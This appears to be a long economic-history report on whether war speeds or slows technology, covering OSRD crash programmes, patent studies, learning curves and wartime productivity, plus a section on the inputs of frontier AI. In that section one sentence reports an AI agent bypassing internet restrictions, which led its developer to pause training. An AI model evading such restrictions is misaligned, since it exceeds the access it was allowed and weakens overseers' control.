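# Whether war speeds up or slows down technology, and what conflict would do to the path to advanced AI

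## What the question asks and how an answer can be measured

Economic historians have argued for more than a century about whether war speeds up technology or slows it down. People who think war drives invention usually begin with mass-produced penicillin, radar, the atomic bomb and early electronic computers, which all came out of the Second World War. Doubters point to bombed cities, dead scientists and the research that never happened because scientists were designing weapons. The dispute now matters for artificial intelligence (AI), because the most capable AI systems depend on a few chip factories, very large data centres and private money. A war could destroy or cut off some of these, and a government at war could put more resources into others.

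### What "war drives technology" can mean

In 1943 the economist Lionel Edie wrote, in a paper circulated by the explosives maker Hercules Powder Company, that Americans were getting as much scientific progress in two or three years of war as they ordinarily got in 40 or 50. The economic historian John Nef (1944), in *Wars and the Rise of Industrial Civilization, 1640-1740*, objected that Edie had made no effort to prove the figure, and that by "scientific progress" he meant little more than machinery and devices. Nef distinguished general theory pursued for the sake of knowledge, practical research that also adds to theory, and improvements to a tool or process that teach nothing beyond the tool. War may speed up work on tools while holding back theory. Nef thought this would matter in the long run, since inventors draw on a stock of theory and do not fully replenish it.

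A war can also spread a technology that already exists. Researchers had discovered penicillin before 1939, and the war led to factories that made millions of doses. This wider use may have mattered more to patients than the discovery did, but it is weak evidence that war produces discoveries.

Economists distinguish the rate of invention (how much new technology appears) from its direction (which kinds appear). A government that moves a thousand engineers from refrigerators to radar has changed the direction. Whether it has also changed the rate depends on whether the engineers work longer or better than before, and on whether anyone fills their old jobs.

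The answer also depends on the country. Some countries are war sites, with fighting on their own soil, while others fight elsewhere. Goldstein's *War and Economic History* lists the British in the Napoleonic Wars and the Americans in both world wars among those who escaped the worst destruction while it weakened their rivals. So a country can come out of a war with a technological lead even if the war has slowed technology in the world as a whole. Estimates of the cost of war across countries therefore need to separate war sites from other belligerents.

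The answer also depends on the period studied. The American armed forces created the satellite navigation system GPS for their own use, and firms took it up widely only in the 1990s. Benefits like this, which spread from military research to civilian firms or other countries, are called spillovers, and anyone who stops counting when the fighting stops will miss most of them. GPS also came out of preparation for war, when no world war was in progress, and a case for military spending in peacetime is different from a case for fighting.

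### The counterfactual and the opportunity cost

Any claim that war sped up or slowed down a technology depends on an estimate of how the technology would have developed without the war, and of what the people, money and materials used for war would otherwise have produced. A hypothetical case shows how much these estimates affect the answer.

Suppose peacetime engineers would have finished a radio navigation set in year 10, but a war programme finishes it in year 5. Ships and airlines gain $100 million a year from it, so having it five years early is worth 5 × 100 = $500 million. To staff the programme, the government stops two civilian projects, each of which would have brought in $60 million a year. Both teams return after the war and finish six years late, which costs 2 × 6 × 60 = $720 million. Civilians end up $220 million worse off, but the loss is easy to miss because the two delayed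 products don't exist during those six years.

The result changes if one of the civilian projects was about to lose its funding in a slump even without the war. The war then delayed only the other project, at a cost of 360 million, and civilians come out 140 million ahead. The device and its date of arrival are the same in both versions. The only difference is what would have happened without the war, and no archive records that directly.

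The economist John Quiggin built his case against the technological benefits of war on this reasoning in 2015, in a draft book section that he posted on the blog Crooked Timber. He took four standard examples (penicillin, nuclear energy, computers and jet aircraft) and argued that scientists had done the underlying research in the 1920s and 1930s. The war brought a massive push to apply it. In Quiggin's terms, war gives urgency to the "D" of R&D at the expense of the "R", and what society gives up is largely research of the kind that made the wartime successes possible. (He credited the war with hundreds of thousands of jet aircraft. Readers corrected him, one to thousands and another to hundreds, which hurts the example more than the argument.)

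Some of his readers disputed the argument itself. Stephen Clark argued that a loss is real only if the resources would have gone to better uses, not just if they could have, and that this requires identifiable projects that the war stopped. Another reader, writing as Zamfir, observed that wartime development used far more money and people than basic research ever had, so most of the resources must have come from suppressed consumption and postponed investment. A third thought that societies normally spend too little on science and that war pushes them closer to the right amount, though civilian spending could do the same if voters accepted it.

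These are good objections. Quiggin explains where to look for the cost, but not how large it was. Goldstein thinks the costs of war outweigh its benefits overall, but still calls it unclear whether civilian spending of the same money would have produced more innovation.

### Sombart and Nef on the same invention

The German economist Werner Sombart made the classic case for war as a stimulus in *Krieg und Kapitalismus* (War and Capitalism, 1913). He asked how far war had caused capitalism, while other writers had studied the reverse. His introduction, "The double face of war", also took war's destruction seriously. He wrote that war loans drew private fortunes into state treasuries when the money might have financed trade and industry, an opportunity-cost argument made a century before Quiggin's. By Sombart's figures, the English state debt rose from about £262 million in 1793 to £885 million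 in 1816.

Yet Sombart wrote that capitalism would not exist without war. He argued that war made the modern states and won the colonies. Above all, it created standing armies, which built up private fortunes, fostered a capitalist frame of mind and, most important for him, formed a mass market for weapons, food, cloth and ships. He claimed this overriding importance only for the period up to about the end of the eighteenth century, after which he thought many other forces did as much or more.

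Most of this concerns markets and institutions, but Sombart also linked war to technology through a shortage of wood. *Werner Sombart and the Deep Origins of Creative Destruction* (Diebolt, Diebolt and Mishra, 2026) describes his argument that shipbuilding and metalworking for war stripped Europe of its forests, and that the shortage forced people to look for substitutes, which led them to coal and to smelting iron with coke (coal baked to drive off impurities). Sombart held that this change made nineteenth-century capitalism possible.

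Nef studied the same invention, smelting iron with coke, and found that war contributed little to it. Serious attempts to smelt iron with mineral fuel began in the peaceful early years of James I, before the Thirty Years' War raised the demand for weapons. The discovery of coke seems to have come from drying malt for beer. Coke smelting succeeded in about 1709, but ironmasters made little use of it until 1775. Nef asked why progress took so long if war was the main spur to technical work, since metal was the armed forces' most urgent need throughout. He traced the steam engine to the draining of coal mines, and the demand for coal to heating, cooking and mostly peaceful industry.

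Nef's case on coke is stronger than Sombart's because he gives dates and places, while Sombart gives a plausible chain of causes. The older argument also risks mistaking coincidence for cause. By Sombart's own count, Europe had 154 years of war between 1500 and 1700, so anything invented in those two centuries had about a 77 per cent chance of falling in a war year, whether or not war had anything to do with it. Nef mocked the art historian Élie Faure for making this mistake when he credited war with great artists and thinkers because nearly all of them had lived through one.

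Nef accepted that war can sometimes help technology. It can leave behind furnaces, machines and public works that industry then uses, factories can adopt improvements made to weapons, and danger can turn more talent towards technical problems. But he argued that war also draws attention away from the more numerous problems of peacetime industry. "War is not a constant", he wrote, and its effects vary with time and place. His evidence comes from a century of fairly limited warfare, so it cannot show what total war does. He widened the case in *War and Human Progress* (1950). According to the Society for the History of Technology's *John U. Nef*, the book disputed the thesis that the greatest advances came under the pressure of war and stressed war's disruptions.

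### Cowen on the threat of war

The American economist Tyler Cowen argues more narrowly, in a 2014 newspaper column that he excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Is the lack of war hurting economic growth?*, that the possibility of war makes governments get basic decisions right, such as investing in science or freeing up the economy, and that long peace removes the urgency. He accepts that fighting brings death and destruction, and he sets aside the argument that military spending creates jobs. He adds that growth also suffers if war becomes too likely and property too insecure, so the best level of threat for growth alone would be somewhere between none and a great deal.

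His examples only partly fit. The American response to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite of 1957, is a clear case of threat without fighting. But nuclear power and the modern aircraft owe much to an actual war, which the United States fought without having its mainland factories bombed. Vernon Ruttan's work on American military procurement is more relevant to the threat of war and is discussed in the section on military rivalry.

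### TFP, patents and publications

Eloranta and Hoffman's survey of the field, *Cliometric Approaches to War*, describes quantitative studies of war by economic historians as somewhat rare, though much less so in recent decades. Economic historians who measure war's effect on technology mostly use one of three metrics.

The broadest is total factor productivity (TFP), output per combined unit of labour and capital. Economists usually start from a production function in which output Y depends on capital K, labour L and a productivity term A:

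Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Here α is capital's share of national income, often about 0.3. In growth rates (written g) this becomes:

g(A) = g(Y) − α × g(K) − (1 − α) × g(L)

If output grows by 6 per cent, capital by 4 and labour by 3, then TFP grows by 6 − 1.2 − 2.1 = 2.7 per cent. This is the growth that does not come from extra machines or workers, and economists cautiously interpret it as technical progress.

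There are several reasons to be cautious about using total factor productivity (TFP) to measure technological progress in wartime. A factory that adds a second shift produces more with the same machines, so its measured TFP may rise without any new technology. The calculation relies on prices reflecting value, and price controls break that link. Bombers aren't sold on an open market, so statisticians have to value them at what the government paid. If civilian firms first adopt a wartime invention 20 years later, it won't show up in their TFP until then. Most of these problems affect Alexander Field's productivity estimates for the United States in the Second World War.

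Patents measure invention more directly, and researchers can sort them by field to study its direction. But a simple count gives trivial and important patents the same weight, firms keep many processes secret, and governments at war withhold patents on secret work. Publications track open science but leave out most engineering. Physicists who stop publishing in wartime may have stopped doing research, or may be doing more of it in secret. Neither patent nor publication counts show how widely people used the results.

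### The inputs of frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general AI models at a given time and the companies that build them. To make such a model, a company needs:

- compute, the computing capacity (mainly specialised chips in data centres) that trains and runs the model;
- algorithms, the methods of training and running it;
- data, from which the model learns;
- researchers, who improve the methods and carry out the work;
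- money, which for the largest developers comes mostly from private investors and customers;
- electricity, in amounts that can exceed what a single site's grid connection supplies.

Algorithmic progress is the counterpart of TFP here because it lets a developer reach the same result with less compute. If a developer loses half its chips in a year when better methods halve the compute it needs, it can do as much at the end of the year as at the start. With all its chips it could have done twice as much, so it has still lost ground relative to the counterfactual. The inputs also limit one another. A government can double a company's budget in a week, but if the world's chip factories are already running at capacity, most of the extra money will go into higher prices.

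A war's effect on AI has to be measured against the progress expected without the war, and in late 2026 that progress was fast. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates how long a skilled human would take to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. Its estimate was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), though METR warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure anything longer. Epoch AI, a research institute, reported in September 2026 that the best score on its index of AI capabilities had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. On that trend, a war that delayed the most advanced models by a year would leave the best score about 14 points lower than it would otherwise have been.

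The trend is not guaranteed to continue, however. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it would pause further training of its most capable models after one of its agents bypassed internet restrictions (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*). A forecast of AI without war also has to allow for such pauses.

The mechanisms in the rest of the report act on different inputs, and several act on the same input in opposite directions.

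| Mechanism | Main inputs | Possible effect on frontier AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crash research programmes | Researchers, money, algorithms | Concentrate people and funds on one goal |
| Mass production and learning by doing | Compute, electricity | Lower the cost of chips, servers and power equipment as output grows |
| Military rivalry without war | Money, researchers, compute | Gives developers a steady buyer and funder |
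| Wartime demand | Researchers, data, compute | Pulls work towards military uses and away from others |
| Secrecy and broken exchange | Algorithms, researchers | Slow the spread of methods and the movement of people |
| Physical destruction and loss of life | Compute, researchers, electricity | Remove data centres, power supplies and skilled people |
| Blockades and shortages | Compute, electricity | Cut off materials and fuel, or force a search for substitutes |
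| A war over Taiwan | Compute | Stops or reduces the supply of advanced chips |
| Government mobilisation | Money, compute, researchers, electricity | Redirects private companies to state purposes |
| Military competition and caution | No single input | Changes how long developers test a model before they train or release the next |

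## Crash research programmes

A crash programme tries to finish research and development years early by accepting costs that a sponsor would normally refuse. The best-documented examples come from the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), the American agency that organised civilian research for the Second World War. Its contractors worked on radar, penicillin and the early stages of the atomic bomb. Three of the usual examples of war speeding up technology therefore come largely from one agency, in a country whose mainland saw almost no fighting.

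### Where the time comes from

In peacetime a company usually tries one design and moves to the next only if the first fails. It builds a factory once the product works and it has some idea who will buy it. This order saves money, but every step has to wait for the one before.

A government that fears defeat will often pay to get results sooner. Once money is no longer the limit, it can fund several approaches at the same time. Suppose a problem has five possible solutions, each of which takes two years to test and has a 40 per cent chance of working. A sponsor who tests them one by one has a 40 per cent chance of success after two years. Testing all five at once raises that chance to about 92 per cent (1 − 0.6⁵), provided that the approaches succeed or fail independently. The sponsor then pays for five tests and should expect about three of them to fail.

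The steps can also overlap. If research takes two years, a pilot plant one year and a full factory two, the product arrives after five years when each step waits for the one before. A government that starts building during the research might have the product after three years, or it might own a factory for a process that doesn't work. Few companies would take that risk without a guaranteed customer, and in wartime the armed forces will buy nearly anything that helps them. Scientists also work with manufacturers and the armed forces, so they find out early if a design can't be built in quantity or used on a ship.

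None of this makes an experiment run faster, and it helps only if some of the approaches could work. If the underlying science is missing, funding five approaches is no better than funding one.

### How OSRD chose and paid for research

On 12 June 1940 Vannevar Bush, an engineer who ran the Carnegie Institution of Washington, took his proposal to President Roosevelt, who approved a committee of eight. A year later Roosevelt expanded it into the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) and added a medical branch, the Committee on Medical Research. *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) puts OSRD's budget at $6.2 million in 1940–41, $39.6 million in 1941–42 and $142.5 million in 1942–43. Its total spending was more than $536 million, or over $9 billion in 2022 prices. Before the war the whole federal government had invested between a tenth and a hundredth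 as much in research. OSRD had only about 1,500 staff at its peak, because it hired universities and companies to do the research.

Ideas came from OSRD's own scientists, the armed services and Allied governments. For weapons research, a committee voted on proposals every week and Bush made the final decision. Contractors usually started work on a letter of intent, weeks or months before they signed a contract. The contract named a problem and a date for the final report, and left the method to the researchers. It typically ran for about six months, with an informal promise of renewal if the work went well. Several companies refused the first version of the contract because it let the government decide who would own their inventions. OSRD then offered companies first claim on the patents.

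Bush's first condition was that a project should help win the current war. He therefore put the atomic bomb ahead of advanced rockets, which he expected to matter only in later wars. James Conant, the president of Harvard and a senior figure in OSRD, thought basic research should be done before a crisis, and the agency paid mostly for applied work. It also preferred contractors who needed the fewest new staff and buildings to start, so ten states received 90 per cent of the money.

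Scientists were scarcer than money. By October 1941, two months before the attack on Pearl Harbor, OSRD's research already involved 78 per cent of the leading American physicists and 52 per cent of the leading chemists. Quiggin's argument about opportunity cost applies to these scientists. OSRD's accounts don't include the loss of the research they put aside.

### Radar, penicillin and malaria

Before the war, physicists knew that radio waves bounce off ships and aircraft, and several countries had experimental radar. But the equipment worked too poorly at very high frequencies to be of much military use. In the autumn of 1940, a British mission brought the Americans the cavity magnetron, a device that generates powerful microwaves. MIT's Radiation Laboratory started work on 10 November with about 20 scientists, and by January it was testing radar sets on the roof. It eventually employed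 nearly 4,000 people and supported work on more than 100 radar systems. By 1945, the American armed forces had bought over $3 billion of radar.

The magnetron suggests that war can do more than apply old science. Two physicists in Birmingham built the decisive version in early 1940 as part of the British war effort. But they were improving a type of valve that engineers had known since the 1920s, and the principle of radar was older than that. The Radiation Laboratory mostly added engineering, along with help for manufacturers and for the crews who operated the sets.

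Penicillin took longer to get from discovery to use. Alexander Fleming reported in 1929 that a mould stopped bacteria from growing. Ten years later, Howard Florey and Ernst Chain's laboratory in Oxford purified the active substance, but could not make enough for human tests or get drug companies in wartime Britain to make it. Florey went to the United States for help in 1941. The war therefore delayed penicillin in Britain, where it had been discovered, and then sped it up in the United States, which was safer.

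The Committee on Medical Research backed two routes to making penicillin. Nine companies, two universities and the Department of Agriculture tried to synthesise it chemically, which the committee at first thought the better prospect. The other route was to grow the mould in bulk. Synthesis failed during the war, while output from the mould rose from 40 million units a month in 1942 to nearly 650 billion in June 1945. One patient needed about a million units, so monthly production went from enough for 40 people to enough for roughly 650,000. The cost of 100,000 units fell from $20 to under $1. Funding both routes may also have held back mould production, because some companies reportedly hesitated to build plants that a synthetic drug could have made worthless.

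The malaria programme is less famous and its results were more modest. Japan seized Java in 1942 and cut off nearly all the American supply of quinine, the standard treatment. OSRD had ample money and supported parallel tests of more than 14,000 compounds in search of a substitute, but the programme found no new drug in time for the troops. They instead took atabrine, which German chemists had developed before the war and American researchers showed to be safe and effective in 1943. The search did produce chloroquine, which changed the treatment of malaria after the war.

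### The atomic bomb

Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered the fission of uranium in Berlin in December 1938, less than a year before the war. Physicists soon saw that a chain reaction might release enormous amounts of energy. In 1939, at the urging of Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein, Roosevelt set up a committee to study the possibility. Bush's organisation took over the work in June 1940, but its leaders disagreed about whether fission had any military use, and in 1941 the budget was still only a few hundred thousand dollars.

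In October 1941 Bush told Roosevelt that a bomb might be feasible, though he had only laboratory data, and Roosevelt told him to proceed. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December. By May 1942 OSRD was funding five ways of making the explosive material. Three separated the rare isotope uranium-235 and two made plutonium. The scientists in charge proposed pilot plants for all five before they knew whether any would work.

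On 2 December 1942 a team in Chicago produced the first controlled nuclear chain reaction. Their reactor ran at such low power that it would have needed 70,000 years to make enough plutonium for a bomb. By the spring of 1943 the programme had dropped the centrifuge, one of the five methods, and it soon dropped heavy-water reactors too. OSRD handed its work to the army's Manhattan Project on 1 May 1943, and the army tested the first bomb on 16 July 1945.

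By Gross and Sampat's count, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) spent $19 million on fission, about 1 per cent of the roughly $2 billion that the atomic bomb had cost by the end of the war. Most of the $2 billion went to the plants that made uranium-235 and plutonium. This spending mainly made the project faster, because a government in less of a hurry would have built up to plants of that size in stages.

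The army had a bomb three years and nine months after Roosevelt's decision. We can only guess how long it would have taken in peacetime. Physicists were interested in fission as a source of energy from the start and would probably have built a reactor anyway. A peacetime government seems much less likely to have built several giant factories for untested processes, so the war may well have brought the bomb forward by a decade or more. It did less for civilian nuclear power, which produced no electricity until the 1950s.

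### Why the German programme stayed small

The chemists who discovered fission worked in Germany, and the German army took over uranium research soon after the war began. In the winter of 1941–42, just as the Americans were expanding their work, the army concluded that a uranium weapon would not be ready in time to affect the war, and it returned most of the research to civilian control. The programme remained small, with perhaps a hundred scientists in competing groups, while the Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people. The last German experimental reactor, in early 1945, never sustained a chain reaction.

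Historians still argue about why Germany did not build a bomb. After 1933 the Nazi government drove out many of the country's best physicists, several of whom later worked on the Allied bomb. This was a serious loss, but Hahn, Werner Heisenberg and others stayed and could have led a larger effort. The Germans also wrongly concluded from measurements in 1941 that graphite would not work in a reactor, so they relied on heavy water from a single plant in Norway, which Allied saboteurs and bombers attacked in 1943. The army had already given up on a wartime bomb by then, so the attacks cannot explain that decision.

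In August 1945 the British secretly recorded Heisenberg and his colleagues in captivity as they heard about Hiroshima. Their disbelief, and Heisenberg's confused first estimates of how much uranium a bomb would need, fit poorly with some writers' claim that he knew how to build one but held the work back on moral grounds.

The army's own reasoning probably explains the most. It needed weapons soon, its economy was short of labour and materials, and enemy aircraft could reach its factories. The Americans could gamble on five methods at once because they had spare capacity and were not being bombed. Germany did fund a very expensive crash programme on long-range rockets, the technology Bush had judged would come too late for the war. Both governments were under extreme pressure but made opposite choices about which research to rush.

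### Gross and Sampat on the effects after the war

These case histories show that some programmes moved fast, but they provide little evidence about later invention. For *America, Jump-Started*, Gross and Sampat (2023) collected records of all 2,254 OSRD contracts, held by 461 contractors, and identified 3,137 patented inventions that OSRD had funded. At the height of the war, the government funded the research behind nearly one in eight American patents, more than five times the prewar share.

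They divided American patents into clusters, each made up of one technology field in one county. For every cluster they calculated an "OSRD rate", the share of its patents filed between 1941 and 1948 that OSRD had funded. They then estimated:

ln(patents)ᵢ꜀ₜ = Σₜ βₜ × ln(OSRD rate)ᵢ꜀ × yearₜ + αᵢ꜀ + δₜ + εᵢ꜀ₜ

Here i is the county, c the technology field and t the year. The term α removes permanent differences between clusters, δ removes changes common to all clusters in a given year, and ε is the remaining error. The coefficients β, one for each year, measure how patenting changed after 1930 in clusters with a higher OSRD rate compared with those with a lower rate.

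Until 1940, patenting followed parallel trends in the clusters that would receive more OSRD funding and those that would receive less. In the clusters with more funding, it surged during the war, fell back when the war ended, and then grew faster than in the others for decades. Gross and Sampat report that a doubling of the OSRD rate was associated with 20 per cent more patents by 1960 and 30 per cent more by 1970. By then, the most heavily funded clusters were producing 40 to 50 per cent more patents a year than clusters with no OSRD funding. In Middlesex County, Massachusetts, home of the Radiation Laboratory, communications patents rose nearly thirtyfold during the war, fell back to their earlier level, and by 1965 were at more than ten times their pre-war level.

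(The figures for a doubling may be a little high. The notes to their tables read the coefficient directly as the effect of a doubling, but in an equation with logarithms on both sides a coefficient of 0.30 means that doubling the rate multiplies patents by 2^0.30, or about 1.23.)

Gross and Sampat think the growth happened because the wartime work created local groups of skilled people and firms, which then attracted others. New companies appeared in the funded areas, and existing ones moved research there. The growth did not come mainly from wartime contractors or from patents that cited OSRD's inventions, and it was similar in clusters with high and low government funding after the war. But the effect came entirely from counties that had been in the top 5 per cent for patents in the 1930s, and OSRD money did not create lasting centres of invention elsewhere.

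OSRD may have picked fields and places that were about to grow anyway. Gross and Sampat reply that it chose projects for their military value, and that the fields and places it funded followed the same trends as others before 1940. They also quote a 1946 MIT publication which claimed that five years at the Radiation Laboratory had advanced the field by 25 years. That is the laboratory's estimate of its own work, and it is as hard to check as Edie's figure for the whole country. The main equation also uses the same year effects for every technology, so a nationwide boom in electronics could look like an effect of OSRD. But when Gross and Sampat analysed electrical and electronic patents separately, they still found about 40 per cent more patenting by 1970, which suggests that a general boom is not the whole explanation.

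It is harder to tell whether OSRD funding raised total invention, because a comparison between clusters shows only the gap between them. Suppose two clusters each produced 100 patents a year before the war. If the funded one rises to 140 and the other stays at 100, the country gains 40 patents a year. If the funded one rises to 120 and the other falls to 80, the gap is still 40 but the country gains none. Gross and Sampat acknowledge that their clusters affect one another, and they found that patenting fell after the war in clusters with little OSRD funding, perhaps because inventors' work moved to the better-funded ones.

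At the national level, American patenting in the most heavily funded fields grew over 50 per cent more after the war than British and French patenting in the same fields, measured against fields that OSRD had not funded. This is good evidence that the war changed the direction of American invention. It is weaker evidence about the rate, since the result would look the same if inventors had moved into electronics from other fields. Part of the American lead may also reflect wartime damage to British and French laboratories and industries.

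### Wartime medicine

The medical programme was small, at about $21 million for some 570 contracts. In the working paper *The Therapeutic Consequences of the War*, Gross and Sampat (2025) used scientific publications from 1930 to 1970 to compare medical subjects that the programme had funded with those it had not. They found the largest lasting effect in subjects that few people had studied before the war, such as antibiotics and steroids, which still had 50 to 100 per cent more publications a year in 1970 than before the war. Well-established subjects grew quickly during the war, but by 1970 had returned to their 1940 level.

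Basic research in the less-studied subjects grew by 40 to 50 per cent in the long run, more than clinical research did. The applied programme seems to have led to more basic research later because it left scientists with new tools, materials and questions. This counts against Quiggin's argument that war promotes development at the expense of research, but doesn't refute it, since scientists who took up antibiotics may have left other subjects behind.

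Gross and Sampat also repeated the test for the medical problems of the First World War, when no agency like OSRD directed research on them, and found little general effect of war on science. If battlefield demand were enough to drive research, those subjects should have grown too. The United States fought in that war for only 19 months, so the test is fairly weak, but it suggests that money and organisation made the difference in the 1940s.

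### When compression works

The cases point to four conditions for a successful crash programme. The first is that the basic science already exists. It existed for fission, radar and natural penicillin by 1940, but chemists who tried to synthesise penicillin did not yet know the molecule's structure.

A clear target helps managers decide which approaches to stop. The bomb programme could drop the centrifuge in 1943 because everyone agreed on what the plants had to produce. Bush's rule that a project must help to win the current war gave OSRD as a whole a similar way to reject projects. It also left OSRD with little reason to fund research whose purpose nobody could yet name, which includes much basic research.

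A crash programme also needs people and materials that are idle, or at least easy to move. The United States still had high unemployment in 1940, so it could expand while giving up less civilian work than a fully employed economy would have. Its physicists were busy, but they could move to MIT or Chicago within months. Today, private companies already employ many of the leading AI researchers and buy most of the advanced chips. A government "Manhattan Project" for AI that hired the same people and took over the same chips could change who controls the work without adding much to it.

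Finally, the programme needs a safe home territory. British scientists supplied the cavity magnetron and purified penicillin, and American factories produced both in large quantities. The American plants that made material for the bomb took years to build, and no enemy aircraft could reach them.

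## Mass production and learning by doing

The cost of penicillin fell by more than 95 per cent as American factories learned to grow the mould in bulk. Ships, aircraft and armoured cars also became much cheaper to make. Economists call this learning by doing, because workers and managers find better methods as they make more of a product. If firms keep using those methods after a war, the country ends up with more productive factories. Economists agree that the cost of making each weapon fell, but disagree about why, and about whether the lessons were much use after 1945.

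### The learning curve

In 1936 Theodore Wright, who later ran American aircraft production during the war, proposed that the cost of making an aircraft falls by a fixed share each time the total number built doubles. As a formula:

c = c₁ × Z^(−b)

Here Z is cumulative output (everything built so far), c₁ is the cost of the first unit, and b measures how fast costs fall. Each doubling of Z multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). If b is 0.322, each doubling cuts the cost by 20 per cent, which is roughly what Wright found.

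Suppose the first bomber takes 100,000 hours of work and each doubling of total output cuts the hours per plane by 20 per cent. The second bomber then takes 80,000 hours, the fourth 64,000 and the thousandth about 10,800. The two-thousandth takes about 8,700, so the factory has to build another thousand bombers to cut the hours per plane by a further 2,100. War orders should therefore cut costs most for products that industry has barely begun to make. American aircraft were one such product. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) estimates that the industry built about 60,000 planes before the war and about 300,000 during it. If we treat all aircraft as one product, experience rose sixfold, and the same 20 per cent rate would cut costs by about 44 per cent.

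The learning curve shows only that costs fall as experience grows. A plant may have a lot of experience because it was efficient to begin with and the government kept sending it orders. Costs may also fall because the plant bought better machines or lowered quality.

### Liberty ships

Economists have used the Liberty ship, a standard welded cargo ship, as a textbook case of learning. According to *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson, 1999), sixteen American yards delivered 2,699 of them in four years, the largest production run of any class of ship. Hours of work per ship fell steeply, and a well-known 1965 study by Leonard Rapping attributed this to experience.

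The economist Peter Thompson used National Archives records that earlier researchers had not. His early draft, Thompson (1997), showed that at Calship, one of the largest yards, output per worker rose together with capital per worker. Quality also fell, with ships becoming more likely to develop fractures serious enough to endanger their crews. The published version, Thompson (2001), found that including the new capital data changes estimates of the learning rate, and that the yards achieved part of their measured productivity gains by lowering quality. The yards probably learned, but much less than the fall in hours suggests.

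Some researchers had also claimed that the yards quickly forgot what they had learned as workers left and production slowed. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, found far less forgetting, and possibly none.

### Separating experience from time

Lafond and his co-authors wanted to know how much of the fall in cost came from experience and how much would have come anyway as methods improved. They added a time trend to Wright's formula:

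c = c₀ × Z^(−b) × e^(−at)

The term e^(−at) lowers the cost by a steady percentage each month, however much the factory produces. In peacetime it is hard to estimate a and b separately, because output usually grows at a steady rate, so experience rises in step with time. But wartime orders rose and fell sharply as the fighting changed. Ford, for example, raised its output of the M-20 armoured car to 400 a month by September 1943 and cut it sharply by the following spring. Hours per car kept falling throughout, which suggests the total built mattered more than the monthly rate.

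Low costs are also less likely to have caused high demand during the war, because the armed forces ordered what they needed at the front and cared more about speed than price. Lafond and colleagues assembled three sets of American data. The savings per doubling in this table follow from their estimates of b, which allow for the time trend.

| Data | Number of series | Saving per doubling of experience | Share of the fall in cost due to the time trend |
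| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hours of work per unit, mostly aircraft | 152 | 14% | 33% |
| Full unit cost of munitions | 523 | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices by army branch | 7 | 7% | 54% |

The published article, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), concludes that experience and the outside trend mattered to a roughly similar degree. The evidence on contract prices is the weakest of the three, because the effect of experience disappears when each army branch has its own time trend. The gap between 14 and 4 per cent also matters. The data on hours cover mostly aircraft, which improved unusually fast, and leave out the cost of the machines that saved the labour.

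The time trend captures any improvement that did not depend on how many units of that product a factory had made. Wartime research could have produced some of that improvement, and Lafond and his colleagues had no monthly data on research for each product, so the trend is not a reliable estimate of what would have happened in peacetime. Their study is good evidence that large orders lower the cost of making a given product, but it does not show whether the war made industry as a whole more productive.

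### Aircraft plants under pressure

In *Learning by Necessity* (2024), the economist Ethan Ilzetzki accounted for the government's preference for efficient plants, using monthly reports that aircraft makers had sent to the Army Air Forces. His working paper, Ilzetzki (2023), describes 61 plants that made 83 models. The production lines with the most experience had already been more productive the year before, so the usual learning curve partly reflects efficient plants winning orders.

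To get around this, Ilzetzki looked for changes in demand that were unrelated to a plant's own efficiency. He divided aircraft into six broad types, such as bombers, fighters and transports, and predicted each plant's orders from the output of all the other plants making the same type. After Pearl Harbor, for instance, the American strategy required many more bombers, so orders rose at bomber plants whether or not they were efficient.

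Ilzetzki found that an extra 1 per cent of demand raised a production line's TFP (output per combined unit of labour and capital) by about a third of a per cent within a year. The gain was about twice as large in plants that were already using their buildings and machines intensively when the war began. He calls this "learning by necessity". A plant with no spare capacity can't meet a new order by adding a shift, so it has to find a better method.

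Before the war, workers had built aircraft largely by hand to each customer's specifications. Under wartime pressure, plants moved to assembly lines with standard parts, often with advice from the car industry. They also sent work to smaller feeder plants, whose share of the hours in a typical aircraft rose from 10 to 30 per cent. Managers tried to reduce absenteeism with better working conditions, childcare and prize draws for perfect attendance.

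This is the strongest evidence that wartime demand made factories more productive. But Ilzetzki compares plants with one another, so his method cannot show how much the whole industry gained, a limit it shares with Gross and Sampat's comparison of patent clusters. The detailed records also end with the war. He did find that strained plants with 10 per cent more wartime output had about 1.3 per cent more growth in patents over the next decade, relative to less strained plants. This is a hint of a small lasting effect.

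### Field's case that productivity fell

Alexander Field, an economic historian at Santa Clara University, accepts that unit costs fell but denies that American manufacturing became more productive. *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War* (2025) summarises the argument of his 2022 book of the same name. Field compares 1941 with 1948 because both were close to ordinary peacetime years. The United States had spent only about 5 per cent of its wartime defence total by December 1941, and by 1948 its factories had returned to civilian goods.

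Field uses the standard formula for TFP growth, with weights of 0.3 for capital and 0.7 for labour. Output is the sum of durable and non-durable goods production, corrected for consumer prices. Labour is the number of full-time workers, adjusted for weekly hours. Capital, which includes government-owned factories run by private companies, grew by 6.75 per cent a year, so it should have added 0.3 × 6.75 = 2.03 points a year to output. Field's result implies that output grew by only 0.63 points a year after subtracting labour's contribution. TFP growth was therefore 0.63 − 2.03 = −1.40 per cent a year, compared with +3.05 per cent from 1929 to 1941.

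US manufacturing productivity fell by 1.40 per cent a year from 1941 to 1948, leaving it about 9 per cent below its 1941 level. At its earlier growth rate, it would have risen by about 24 per cent. Field (2023), in *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, estimates that it fell faster during the war, by 5.1 per cent a year from 1941 to 1945. He blames the sudden change in what factories made, the hoarding and stoppages that came with shortages, and the loss of supplies such as natural rubber.

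The −1.40 figure depends heavily on the government's factories. By Field's estimates, they added 8 per cent to the private capital stock in 1941 and 32 per cent in 1948. Without them, capital would have grown about 2.9 points a year more slowly, and TFP would have fallen by only about 0.5 per cent a year. Field's earlier paper, *The Impact of World War II on the Growth of U.S. Potential* (2017), gives a similar figure of −0.55 per cent.

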